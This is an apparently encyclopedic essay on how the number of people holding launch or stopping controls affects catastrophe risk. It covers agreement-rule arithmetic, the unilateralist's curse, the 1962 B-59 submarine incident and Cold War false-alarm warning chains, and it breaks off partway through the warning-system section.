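# Human control over dangerous technology: how the number of people holding critical controls affects the probability of catastrophe

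## The argument and its arithmetic

Human control over dangerous technology concerns who can start a catastrophe, who can stop one, and how many of them must agree first. The question arose with nuclear weapons, where a decision to fire has to pass through crews, locks and codes. It now also applies to airliner cockpits, stocks of dangerous viruses and the most capable AI systems. A *critical control* is a switch, key, code, stock or legal power that can be used to start or stop a catastrophe. Its *holders* are the people or bodies who can use it or who must agree to its use. A missile officer with a launch key is a holder, and so is a government that stores smallpox virus.

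Much of the interest in the subject comes from two Cold War stories. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, reported a computer's warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Many people have drawn an argument from these stories, and its strongest form is as follows.

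A nuclear war does not start by itself. Someone has to read a screen, someone has to pass the report upward, someone has to give an order and someone has to turn a key. If the catastrophe needs the acts of a few identifiable people, each of them is a chance for judgment, doubt or conscience to stop it. A person can notice something the designers never planned for, such as that a single missile is an odd way to begin a war. A person can distrust an instrument, or refuse because the act is monstrous. A machine wired to fire on a signal has no such moment. Nor do the people have to be unusually brave. If four people act in sequence, and each has only a one-in-five chance of balking at a wrong order, the order gets through 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. (That assumes each balks or complies independently of the rest, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

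The Uehiro Centre's *Petrov Day*, a 2014 post on an Oxford ethics blog, makes the same case in moral terms, arguing that one person's act can occasionally matter for the whole species. It also warns that people had collectively built a system that could have started a nuclear war because sunlight reflected off clouds, and it treats this as at least as important as the man who happened to be on shift.

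The argument faces two rival claims. The first is that when few people hold the power, one bad or mistaken person is enough to cause a catastrophe. A small group that could refuse to act could also go wrong, and if one person holds all the power, nobody else's good sense can prevent a mistake. The second is that when many people hold the power, someone will eventually act. If twenty people each have it, the outcome depends on whoever has the worst judgment that day.

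The two complaints, one about too few people and the other about too many, can both be right because "the number of holders" can mean either the number of people who must agree before a given control works or the number of separate controls in the world, each usable without the rest. Two officers might hold the two keys to one missile, or each might have a missile and a key of his own. There are two holders in both cases, but the second officer is a check on the first if they share a missile and a second source of danger if they don't.

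### Starting, stopping, and weapons that must do both

A holder can make two kinds of error. *Mistaken action* is using a control when they shouldn't, such as launching on a false alarm. *Mistaken refusal* is failing to use a control when they should. The harm from each error depends on what the control does.

Starting a dangerous process by mistake causes the catastrophe, while mistakenly refusing to start it usually only causes a delay, so everyone who holds a starting control should have to agree before using it. For a stopping control, the more dangerous mistake is failing to act, so any one holder should be able to use it. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency brake for no reason makes people late, but a brake that needed three signatures could kill them. Most of the confusion about whether "more people in the loop" is safer comes from not specifying which kind of control is meant.

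Nuclear weapons resist this tidy treatment, because the same launch control has to satisfy both demands. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, their comparison of launch procedures across the nuclear-armed states, use the political scientist Peter Feaver's name for the problem, the *always/never dilemma*. The weapons should always fire when a legitimate authority orders it, and never fire otherwise. "Never" matters for the obvious reason. "Always" matters because deterrence is supposed to rest on an enemy's certainty that retaliation will come, even after a surprise attack has killed leaders and cut communications. Every lock or extra signature that helps with "never" is one more thing that can fail when the order is real. At the extreme, a strong preference for "always" leads toward systems meant to launch after the leaders are dead. (Whether refusing to retaliate would be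 a mistake at all, once deterrence has already failed, is a moral question, and plenty of people would answer no. In the arithmetic a refusal counts as mistaken only from the point of view of whoever designed the system.)

The usual compromise is the *two-person rule*, under which no one may perform a critical step alone. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the rule can require two simultaneous physical actions, two halves of one code, the presence of a second official to verify the order, or separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. They also distinguish authority, the legal right to order a weapon's use, from ability, the physical power to carry out that order. The two-person rule divides ability, which makes it harder for a launch crew to fire without orders, but by itself it does nothing about a bad order from someone entitled to give one.

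*Launch on warning* makes the dilemma worse. Under this policy, a country launches its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attack can destroy them. It was official Soviet strategy in 1983, according to the Uehiro Centre. A holder who waits for proof may lose the weapons, and has only minutes to resolve any doubt. Everyone from the duty officer to the head of state is also judging the same sensor reports, so they are liable to make the same error at the same time.

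### Three holders, three rules

An *agreement rule* sets how many of a control's holders must agree before the control works. Suppose there are three holders, and on a false alarm each has a 10% chance of wanting to act, independently of the other two. The 10% is illustrative, as are all the inputs that follow; nobody has measured such a rate.

A single holder would act mistakenly 10% of the time. If any one of the three can act, mistaken action is avoided only when all three judge correctly, so its probability is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, nearly three times that of a single holder. If a majority is needed, at least two must be wrong together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If all three must agree, the probability is 0.1³ = 0.1%, a hundredth of the single holder's.

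If use of the control is warranted and each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the order reverses. The any-one rule fails only if all three refuse, which happens 0.1% of the time, while unanimity fails if any one of them refuses, which happens 27.1% of the time.

| Rule for three holders | Mistaken action | Mistaken refusal | Mistaken action when the three share one view half the time |
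|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.05% |

If at least k of n holders must agree, the chance that enough of them want to act is the sum of the chances that exactly k, k + 1, and so on up to n of them do. The chance that exactly j holders want to act is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where p is each holder's chance of wanting to act and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n.

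*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses this trade-off for company projects rather than missiles. It compares an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. The first approves more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the better rule depends on those cases. If the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average, it is better to let either person approve them. Otherwise, it is better to require both.

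Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the result to committees of any size. Majority rule is best in one special case, where members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and a project picked at random would break even. As the harm from a bad project grows relative to the benefit of a good one, the best rule requires more votes for approval.

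Their condition for unanimity is easy to work out for the three holders above. A two-to-one split in favour of acting is nine times as likely on a real occasion as on a false one. So unanimity beats majority rule when the expected harm of acting on false occasions is more than nine times the expected benefit of acting on real ones. For a nuclear launch control, where false alarms far outnumber attacks, that ratio seems very unlikely to be under nine.

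The same arithmetic shows that even a unanimous decision to launch is probably wrong when real alarms are rare enough. Suppose one alarm in ten thousand is real, and launching on a false alarm would be exactly as bad as not launching on a real one. All three holders, judging independently, are 729 times likelier to agree to launch if the attack is real (0.9³ against 0.1³). But false alarms are 9,999 times as common as real ones, so when all three agree, the odds are still about fourteen to one that the alarm is false. Unanimity is already the strictest agreement rule, so no other rule for three such people would fix this. It would take better evidence, or more people who judge independently.

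### When the holders are wrong together

All of this assumes that the officers judge independently. Three officers looking at the same false display do not, because it can mislead them all. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Shared training to trust the computer can have the same effect, as can a senior officer who speaks first.

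A crude model of this assumes that the three holders share a single view half the time and judge independently the other half. When they share a view, they are in effect one person, who is wrong 10% of the time. Overall, unanimity fails with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 5.05%. This is about a twofold improvement over one person, compared with a hundredfold improvement if the holders always judged independently.

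Adding people barely helps, either. The figure is 5.5% with two holders, 5.05% with three, and would still be 5% with a hundred, because everyone shares one view half the time, and those cases alone contribute 5%. A designer should instead put money into a second, different kind of sensor, or into letting the second officer reach a judgment before hearing the first. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can even create new ways to fail.

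By contrast, shared error lowers the risk under the any-one rule, from 27.1% to 18.6%, because three people who think alike are less likely to include one with an odd opinion than three who think differently. Correlation therefore narrows the gap in risk between the rules. The loosest rule is 271 times as dangerous as the strictest when the holders think independently, but less than four times as dangerous when they have half-shared views. Any large safety benefit from requiring several people's consent therefore depends on how independently those people think.

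### Many controls

The risk rises with the second count, the number of separate controls. Suppose there are nine, the number of known nuclear-armed states that Lewis and Tertrais covered, and each has a 0.1% chance of misuse in a given year (again an illustrative figure, not a measured one). The chance that at least one is misused is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9% a year. Over fifty years it reaches 36%, against roughly 5% for a single control.

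Sah and Stiglitz show that if m separate units each need n people to agree, and each person agrees with probability p, the chance that at least one unit acts is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. Suppose nine units face the same temptation and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to act. The chance that at least one unit acts wrongly is 61% if one person decides in each, 8.6% if two must agree, and 0.9% if three must agree. While the danger is small, requiring one more person in each unit divides it by about ten, and adding another unit increases it only by that unit's own small share.

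So requiring more people to agree is a powerful way to offset a growing number of controls, provided those people decide independently. If the three people in each unit share one view half the time, the probability rises from 0.9% to 37%.

"One bad person is enough" is an objection to letting one person use a control alone (n = 1), and "someone will eventually act" is an objection to having many controls (a large m). Neither is an objection to having few starting controls that each need several people's agreement, and the original argument was for something like that. The formula leaves out how countries respond to each other's nuclear launches. One country's launch gives another a reason to launch, so the nine arsenals are hardly independent after the first launch.

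### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered groups whose members all mean well and can each undertake a project without the others' consent. They argued that harmful projects go ahead too often in such groups, and that the problem gets worse as the group grows.

In the model, a project has a true value to the world, V*, which may be negative. Each of N agents has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. An agent goes ahead if and only if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful project, the chance p that one agent wrongly estimates a positive value is 1 − F(−V*), where F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the any-one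 rule from the table above with N in place of three.

Suppose a project is worth −1 and agents' estimates of its value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half, and with five it is 58%. For example, five agents might estimate the value at −1.9, −1.3, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. Their average is −0.9, which is close to the truth, but the fifth agent goes ahead because its estimate is positive, and the other four don't prevent this by doing nothing. The largest of five such errors averages about 1.16, so the most optimistic agent will typically value the project at slightly above zero.

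Economists call a version of this in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is the one who overestimated most and so tends to overpay. It is also the reverse of the wisdom of crowds. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys results showing that many people voting together tend to outperform one person under suitable conditions. Those results concern the middle of a set of opinions, while the curse concerns the highest one, which moves further from the truth as the group grows.

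Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The problem is therefore different from that of madmen and terrorists, and in some ways harder, since vetting people for good character would not help. In their clearest historical example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. They also describe how a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, after four governments had each decided to keep it secret. They say it is too soon to judge whether publishing it was wrong.

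The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when a project needs everyone's cooperation and any single agent can block it. The agent who most underestimates the project's value then decides the outcome, so good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld would have released him if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

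Petrov belongs in the mirror case, as a blocker rather than an initiator, though people often misplace him. He was one link in a chain that might have led to a launch, and he declined to pass the alarm on as real. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, instead counts him with Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among unilateralists who did great good, as evidence against worrying about the curse. The model predicts that a system with many possible blockers will act too seldom, but almost anyone would prefer that error when the action is a nuclear launch on a computer's warning. The curse and the argument from human refusal are therefore compatible, and even support each other, since the curse is a reason to have few people who can each start a catastrophe and the argument from refusal is a reason to have many who can each stop one.

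### Conformity and its limits

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, someone who is acting for the common good and could undertake or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act (or block) too often. They describe three ways to comply.

The first is to share the evidence and see whether the disagreement goes away. Often it doesn't, and talking can itself be dangerous, as when the question is whether to publish a weapon's design. The second is to discount one's own estimate, which the reply below discusses. The third is to keep one's opinion but leave the decision to the group or one of its members. Even an absurd rule for choosing who decides works well. If only the tallest of the five agents may decide, the chance of a wrong go-ahead on the project worth −1 drops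 from 58% to 16%, the same as for a lone agent. A majority vote among the five lowers it to about 3%.

Groups have sometimes managed this. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. National law can do the same within a country, but internationally it may only shift the problem to governments, because the most optimistic government will be the one that permits the project. The result of a vote also depends on who votes. If the voters are those able to act, they will include the enthusiasts who built the capability and exclude people who never built it because they thought it unwise.

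Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that if everyone had followed the principle in the past, the result might well have been worse, since so much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among people with his security clearance. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have done some good in societies that were too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, their 2013 working paper, also raised the objection that conformity makes it easier for groups that are already powerful to act together, a point the published version dropped. In its example, each mafia boss in a cartel can wreck it by walking out, and society is better off if the bosses do not defer to one another.

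That objection applies directly to critical controls. A norm of deferring to the group would restrain a lone scientist tempted to release something dangerous, but it would also lead an officer who doubts a wrong order to go along with the others. Strictly read, the principle covers blocking as well as acting, so the officer would have to discount his doubts. It is better to apply the principle to decisions to activate a control and relax it for refusals, because wrongly activating a control does far more harm than wrongly refusing to.

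Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that the curse often doesn't matter in practice because institutions already contain the damage. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug, for example, can safely pass it along because years of trials exist to catch the mistake. He expects the curse to matter for risks of rare but enormous harm, in areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies that nobody has yet learned to regulate. Most of the controls that warrant concern fall into at least one of these categories.

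### Agents who allow for the curse

The strength of the result depends on the agents being naive, meaning that each acts on its own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. Bidders who know about the winner's curse bid lower, and well-meaning agents can similarly be more cautious about acting.

The reasoning is that my decision matters only if everyone else holds back, so I should judge the project as if everyone else had already looked at it and declined. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and four people each receive an independent verdict that is right 75% of the time. Mine is favourable. If the other three would have acted on favourable verdicts, my choice matters only when all three received unfavourable ones. With one favourable verdict and three unfavourable, the chance that the project is good is 10%. I should therefore hold back, even though the only verdict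 I have seen is favourable.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for. In their example, where the true value and the errors are drawn from the same bell curve, two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. That threshold cuts the chance that any of four agents wrongly goes ahead with the project worth −1 from about 50% to about 9%. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, down from nearly always. The agents don't need to communicate to do this, but they do need to know roughly how many of them there are. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that when identical agents all follow the best strategy they can share, none of them could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

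So agents who allow for the curse can largely avoid it, at least when there are few of them and they can detect small differences in value. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, notes that it is unclear whether even rational and altruistic agents still avoid it as their number grows, and that a majority vote would serve them far better.

This reasoning leads to a regress. If everyone holds back because of it, others' inaction is no longer evidence that they saw something bad, and each person can trust their own verdict again. The stable outcome is for each person with a favourable verdict to go ahead only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time for fifteen people whose verdicts are right 75% of the time. A bad project still goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive agents and 2% for a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people will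 often reason like this, and they treat it as the least practical of their three routes.

The same reasoning causes trouble under the opposite rule, where everyone must agree before a control works. My refusal then matters only if all the others are ready to go ahead, so they have presumably seen something convincing, and perhaps I should drop my doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modeled juries on this logic and found that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity requirement can produce high rates of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The chance of convicting an innocent person can even rise with the size of the jury. The officer with the second key could easily think the same way about the officer with the first. If he does, the 0.1% in the table is far too low.

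There is some evidence that people think like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put subjects in groups of three or six facing a jury-like choice. Under unanimity, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted the groups' overall verdicts less well than it fitted the individuals' votes. The problem may be fixable. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that once a model includes communication between jurors or the possibility of a mistrial, there are general conditions under which honest voting is stable again, and unanimity then does better than any other rule. For a launch crew, it therefore matters whether the two officers can talk before they turn their keys, and what happens if they disagree.

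## The Soviet submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 was involved in a fairly well-attested near miss (an event that could have led to catastrophe and did not). In the usual account, the captain of the cornered submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, his political officer agreed, and Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the rules also required, refused. The vote is not well attested, and the evidence that the rules required all three men to consent is thin.

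Much of what English-speaking historians know about the incident comes from the work of Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) drew on eyewitness interviews and new Russian publications to conclude that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons. She and the Archive have since published more testimony, and some of the accounts conflict.

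### The voyage and the orders

Four diesel submarines of the type NATO called Foxtrot left the Kola Bay, in the Soviet Arctic, on 1 October, bound for a planned base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Drent (2003), who compared the submariners' recollections with US Navy records in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, notes that the boats had never carried nuclear warheads and that a special officer travelled with each warhead. The sailing orders were contradictory, because a boat had to average about five knots to stay hidden but ten to arrive on time. On 23 October, the day after President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba, Moscow told the commanders to take up patrol areas instead.

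Accounts differ on when the submarine commanders could use the nuclear torpedo. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veteran submarine officers, reported that they could use it only on a special order from the defence minister. Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer, wrote that an admiral had told the commanders they could also use it if the Americans attacked. Drent finds this less credible because Huchthausen invented the dialogue and because a commander in the same book later reads the stricter rule in his secret instructions. But the National Security Archive (2012) also reports spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

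Two documents only partly clarify the rules for using nuclear torpedoes. Arkhipov's 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, cites a written instruction allowing the use of conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of armed attack, but does not give the rule for nuclear ones. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), sent on 27 October itself, barred the Soviet commander in Cuba from using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. It lists missiles and aircraft but not torpedoes.

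A written ban and a spoken permission could easily have coexisted. A captain under attack with no working radio would then have had to decide which one his superiors intended him to follow.

### 27 October

An American patrol aircraft sighted B-59 on 25 October. Carrier aircraft found it again early on the 27th and began dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Helicopters and then three destroyers joined them. Washington had sent the Soviet government notice beforehand that four or five harmless explosions meant a submarine should surface heading east. Kennedy disliked the plan. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that his brother Robert recorded the president as being most worried during the discussion of these charges. Neither man knew that the submarines had nuclear weapons.

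Accounts differ on whether B-59's crew knew what the explosions meant. Drent says that Savitsky had received the signaling procedure in a broadcast from Moscow, but the Soviet commanders told the Archive in interviews that they never got it. Even a captain who had read the message might have doubted it, given the noise. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, published by the Archive, the signals officer compared the experience to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men below.

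By then the batteries were almost flat, leaving only emergency lighting. The submarine's systems had broken down in tropical water, and the temperature was 45–50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C near the engines. Orlov remembered carbon dioxide near a deadly level and duty officers fainting one after another. B-59 surfaced after dark that evening. By Drent's account, American forces had held it underwater for about eighteen hours. The crew of the destroyer *Cony* asked by signal lamp what ship it was, and the submarine's crew answered "Ship X". Five destroyers soon surrounded the submarine, and aircraft with bright lights flew over and photographed it. Two days later, with its batteries charged, it dived without warning and escaped.

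### What the witnesses say

Savitsky had died by the time his fellow commanders discussed the incident at a Moscow conference in 1997. Orlov, who was 25 in 1962 and led nine radio-intercept specialists aboard B-59, told his story to Mozgovoi. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was travelling on B-59 and spoke about the incident in public only once, at the 1997 conference. Ryurik Ketov commanded another of the four boats, B-4, so his account is second-hand. Savranskaya interviewed him in 2012, and the National Security Archive (2022) published what he said. Anatoly Leonenko commanded a torpedo unit on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov was its navigator. Peace News summarises their recollections from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*.

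| Witness | When the danger came | Did Savitsky order the nuclear torpedo readied? | What Arkhipov did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, below deck | Submerged | Yes | Savitsky consulted him and the political officer, then surfaced |
| Arkhipov, on the conning tower | After surfacing | Does not say | Does not say |
| Ketov, on another submarine | After surfacing | Yes, but the order never reached the torpedo officer | Called Savitsky back and calmed him |
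| Leonenko and Mikhailov, below deck | Submerged, and again after surfacing | Yes | Shouted down from the tower to stop the preparations |

Everyone who addresses the question says that Savitsky gave the order. In Orlov's account, he shouted that war might already have begun and that "we will die, but we will sink them all". There was much doubt about this at first. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have done it. Ketov was one of those commanders, so either he changed his mind or Burr and Blanton's summary was too broad. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, which the Archive takes as a sign that they meant to keep it secret.

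Arkhipov's talk is odd evidence. He was furious with the newspaper that had broken the story in 1995, and called its article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He never mentioned a nuclear order. Yet he volunteered an account of how the disaster might have happened, which he had no obvious reason to do if he wanted to bury the story. He said an aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the tower just before it opened fire, and a commander could have dived on instinct. Once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it.

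Both settings may be correct. If Leonenko and Mikhailov are right, there were two scares. Orlov described the one under water, while Arkhipov and Ketov described the one on the surface, which Orlov did not witness. Accounts of the surface scare still differ. In Ketov's version, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In the *Peace News* version, Savitsky had already reached the control room and ordered the torpedo aimed at the *Cony*, and the signals officer got stuck behind him. Arkhipov then saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour.

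It isn't certain that any aircraft fired. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells. Drent replies that the Tracker aircraft the Russians blamed did not carry machine guns, and that American flight reports mention no firing. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Sherwin, a former member of a US anti-submarine squadron, finds the shooting easy to believe. A signalman on the *Cony* remembered a different aircraft, a Neptune, dropping incendiary flares to light its photographs. Men blinded by the flares could well have mistaken them for gunfire, which would explain why both sides seem sincere.

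None of these witnesses describes a vote. In Orlov's account, Savitsky reined in his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not say what either man advised. Later retellings added to this account. Burr and Blanton, summarising Orlov, wrote that Arkhipov calmed the captain down. In Havana the same month, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Blanton told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The New Atlantis (2015) described Arkhipov staring down two other high-ranking officers to argue for keeping weapons under human control. The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis (Thanks to 1 Submarine) Could Have Ended Very Differently* (2018) adds that Maslennikov concurred with the order.

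### How many officers had to agree?

B-59 is especially useful to the argument because of a claim about how many officers had to agree to fire the torpedo. According to this claim, the captain and the political officer could authorise it on the other three submarines, but B-59 also needed Arkhipov's agreement because he was aboard as a senior brigade officer. The National Interest and The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis how one man saved the world from nuclear war* both make this claim. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order, and her account deserves some weight because she knows the evidence better than almost anyone.

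But the testimony from the time doesn't mention such a rule. In Orlov's account, Savitsky consulted two officers, which fits the rule but also fits ordinary prudence. When Arkhipov explained why the submarine didn't fire, he spoke only of what the commander might have ordered. In Mozgovoi's version, Moscow held the power to authorize firing, and the spoken permission, if it was real, went to the captains.

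The evidence that B-59 needed three votes and the other boats only two is weaker still. Drent says the brigade's staff officers were spread among all four submarines, and Orlov also remembered brigade officers on the boats. The brigade commander was on the voyage too, and he outranked his chief of staff. If a senior brigade officer's presence added a third vote, B-59 was probably not the only boat with one. Perhaps the rule depended on some distinction that no published source explains. Until someone produces the written instructions, the claimed difference is best treated as unconfirmed.

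Whatever he was allowed to do, the captain could not physically fire the weapon by himself. In Orlov's account, Savitsky had to summon the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and tell him to assemble it for use, and other men would have had to work the tube. Any of them could have refused. According to a story Burr and Blanton take from Huchthausen, something similar happened on B-130, another of the four submarines. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The special officer objected that the weapon could not be armed without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

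"Could not be armed" might mean that a rule forbade arming the weapon or that a lock prevented it. None of the B-59 witnesses mentions a coded lock of the kind later called a permissive action link, which prevents arming without a code held elsewhere. If there was only a rule, the man who had just passed out on B-130 was the last barrier to arming the weapon there.

Even if the three-officer rule was real, the third officer was aboard through an accident of posting, as Sherwin stresses, and not by design. His vote might also have added little protection, because the men on B-59 shared the heat, the bad air, the explosions and the silence from Moscow. Their judgments were therefore far from independent, and all three officers were likely to make the same mistake. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov differed from the others because he stayed on the tower a few seconds longer and could see the signal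 lamps. A calm officer below with the same veto would have known only what Savitsky told him.

Whatever Arkhipov did on B-59, he could not affect the other nuclear-armed Soviet submarines, each of which was a separate starting control. On 27 October at least five Soviet submarines were at sea with six nuclear torpedoes between them. B-75 carried two of the six, and Burr and Blanton say it had orders to defend Soviet transports with any weapons if they came under attack. A sixth submarine, carrying one more nuclear torpedo, sailed for Pearl Harbor the next day.

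### From an order to a war

Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war only if Savitsky's order would otherwise have led to one. Several things had to happen first, including the firing of the torpedo, which Savitsky had only ordered his crew to prepare. He seems to have dropped the idea once while under water, after talking to his officers, and might have done so again. Burr and Blanton thought Soviet commanders were too disciplined to use nuclear weapons deliberately. Orlov believed the main danger was an accident, with exhausted men handling failing machinery. A rule requiring officers to agree before firing does not protect against accidents, which can happen without anyone's agreement.

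Savitsky, the captain, thought that he was under fire and that the war had started, so he had few reasons to wait. Ketov wrote that "mere chance" had held him back, and listed the delay in diving, caused by a jammed stairway, alongside Arkhipov's prudence. If Ketov is right, the delay mattered as much as anyone's good sense.

The type of nuclear torpedo B-59 carried had been shown to work. The Barents Observer's *To the memory of the submarine commanders who fired nuclear torpedoes* (2018) reports that the Soviet navy first launched a nuclear torpedo from a submarine on 10 October 1957, and Drent adds that the shot sank several target ships. Early models had trouble keeping their depth, but the navy improved them, and in October 1961 one of the submarines later sent to Cuba successfully fired a live one. B-59's torpedo might still have failed, because it had spent nearly four weeks in a boat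 where much else had broken. The aircraft carrier *Randolph*, the most valuable target, was about thirteen miles away during the chase, slightly beyond the torpedo's range of 19 kilometres. The destroyers were so close that hitting one would probably have destroyed the submarine too.

Catastrophe would also have required the United States to answer with nuclear weapons. Sherwin calls that response guaranteed, and Burr and Blanton also say it would have happened, noting that American carriers carried nuclear depth charges. Kennedy's conduct that day leaves some room for doubt. After a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, he resisted his military chiefs' advice to bomb the missile site. But a nuclear explosion among American destroyers would have been far harder to tolerate, and Washington couldn't have known that the submarine's captain had acted alone.

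Popular versions usually skip the step between a nuclear depth charge dropped on a submarine in the open ocean and an attack on cities. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out, and Khrushchev announced on the morning of 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. They might have stopped after an exchange at sea, though nobody had ever tried to stop a nuclear exchange.

The world would most likely have survived B-59 without Arkhipov, which is why sceptics call the claim that he "saved the world" flimsy. Suppose that his presence lowered the chance of a launch by ten percentage points, that the torpedo had an 80% chance of working, that a nuclear reply was 50% likely, and that such a reply would have led to general war 25% of the time. Multiplying these guesses gives a 1% chance that his presence prevented a general war. But Kennedy told his press secretary during the crisis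 that a mistake could kill 200 million people, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of two million lives. Even if the true probability were a tenth as high, the expected loss would be 200,000 lives.

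## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1995

Unlike the officers aboard B-59, who had too little information, the staff of missile warning centres on land had instruments, telephones and a steady flow of data. On four well-known occasions between 1979 and 1995, the data seemed to show a nuclear attack. There was no attack, and nobody launched. The usual explanation, that a sensible person overruled a faulty machine, fits some of these alarms much better than others.

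### From the sensor to the leader

After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater described the American warning chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites were meant to detect the heat of a missile's motor just after launch, and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. A Soviet land-based missile would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

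Both kinds of sensor reported to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon command centre; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data straight to all four posts, so duty officers there could compare two displays.

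An ambiguous signal led to a *missile display conference*, a call among the four posts' duty officers held more than a thousand times a year. Meanwhile, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites and told the others whether the launch was a threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. If NORAD's commander thought an attack was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews began protective steps such as preparing airborne command posts to fly. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, who alone could order a launch. By October 1980, nobody had convened one.

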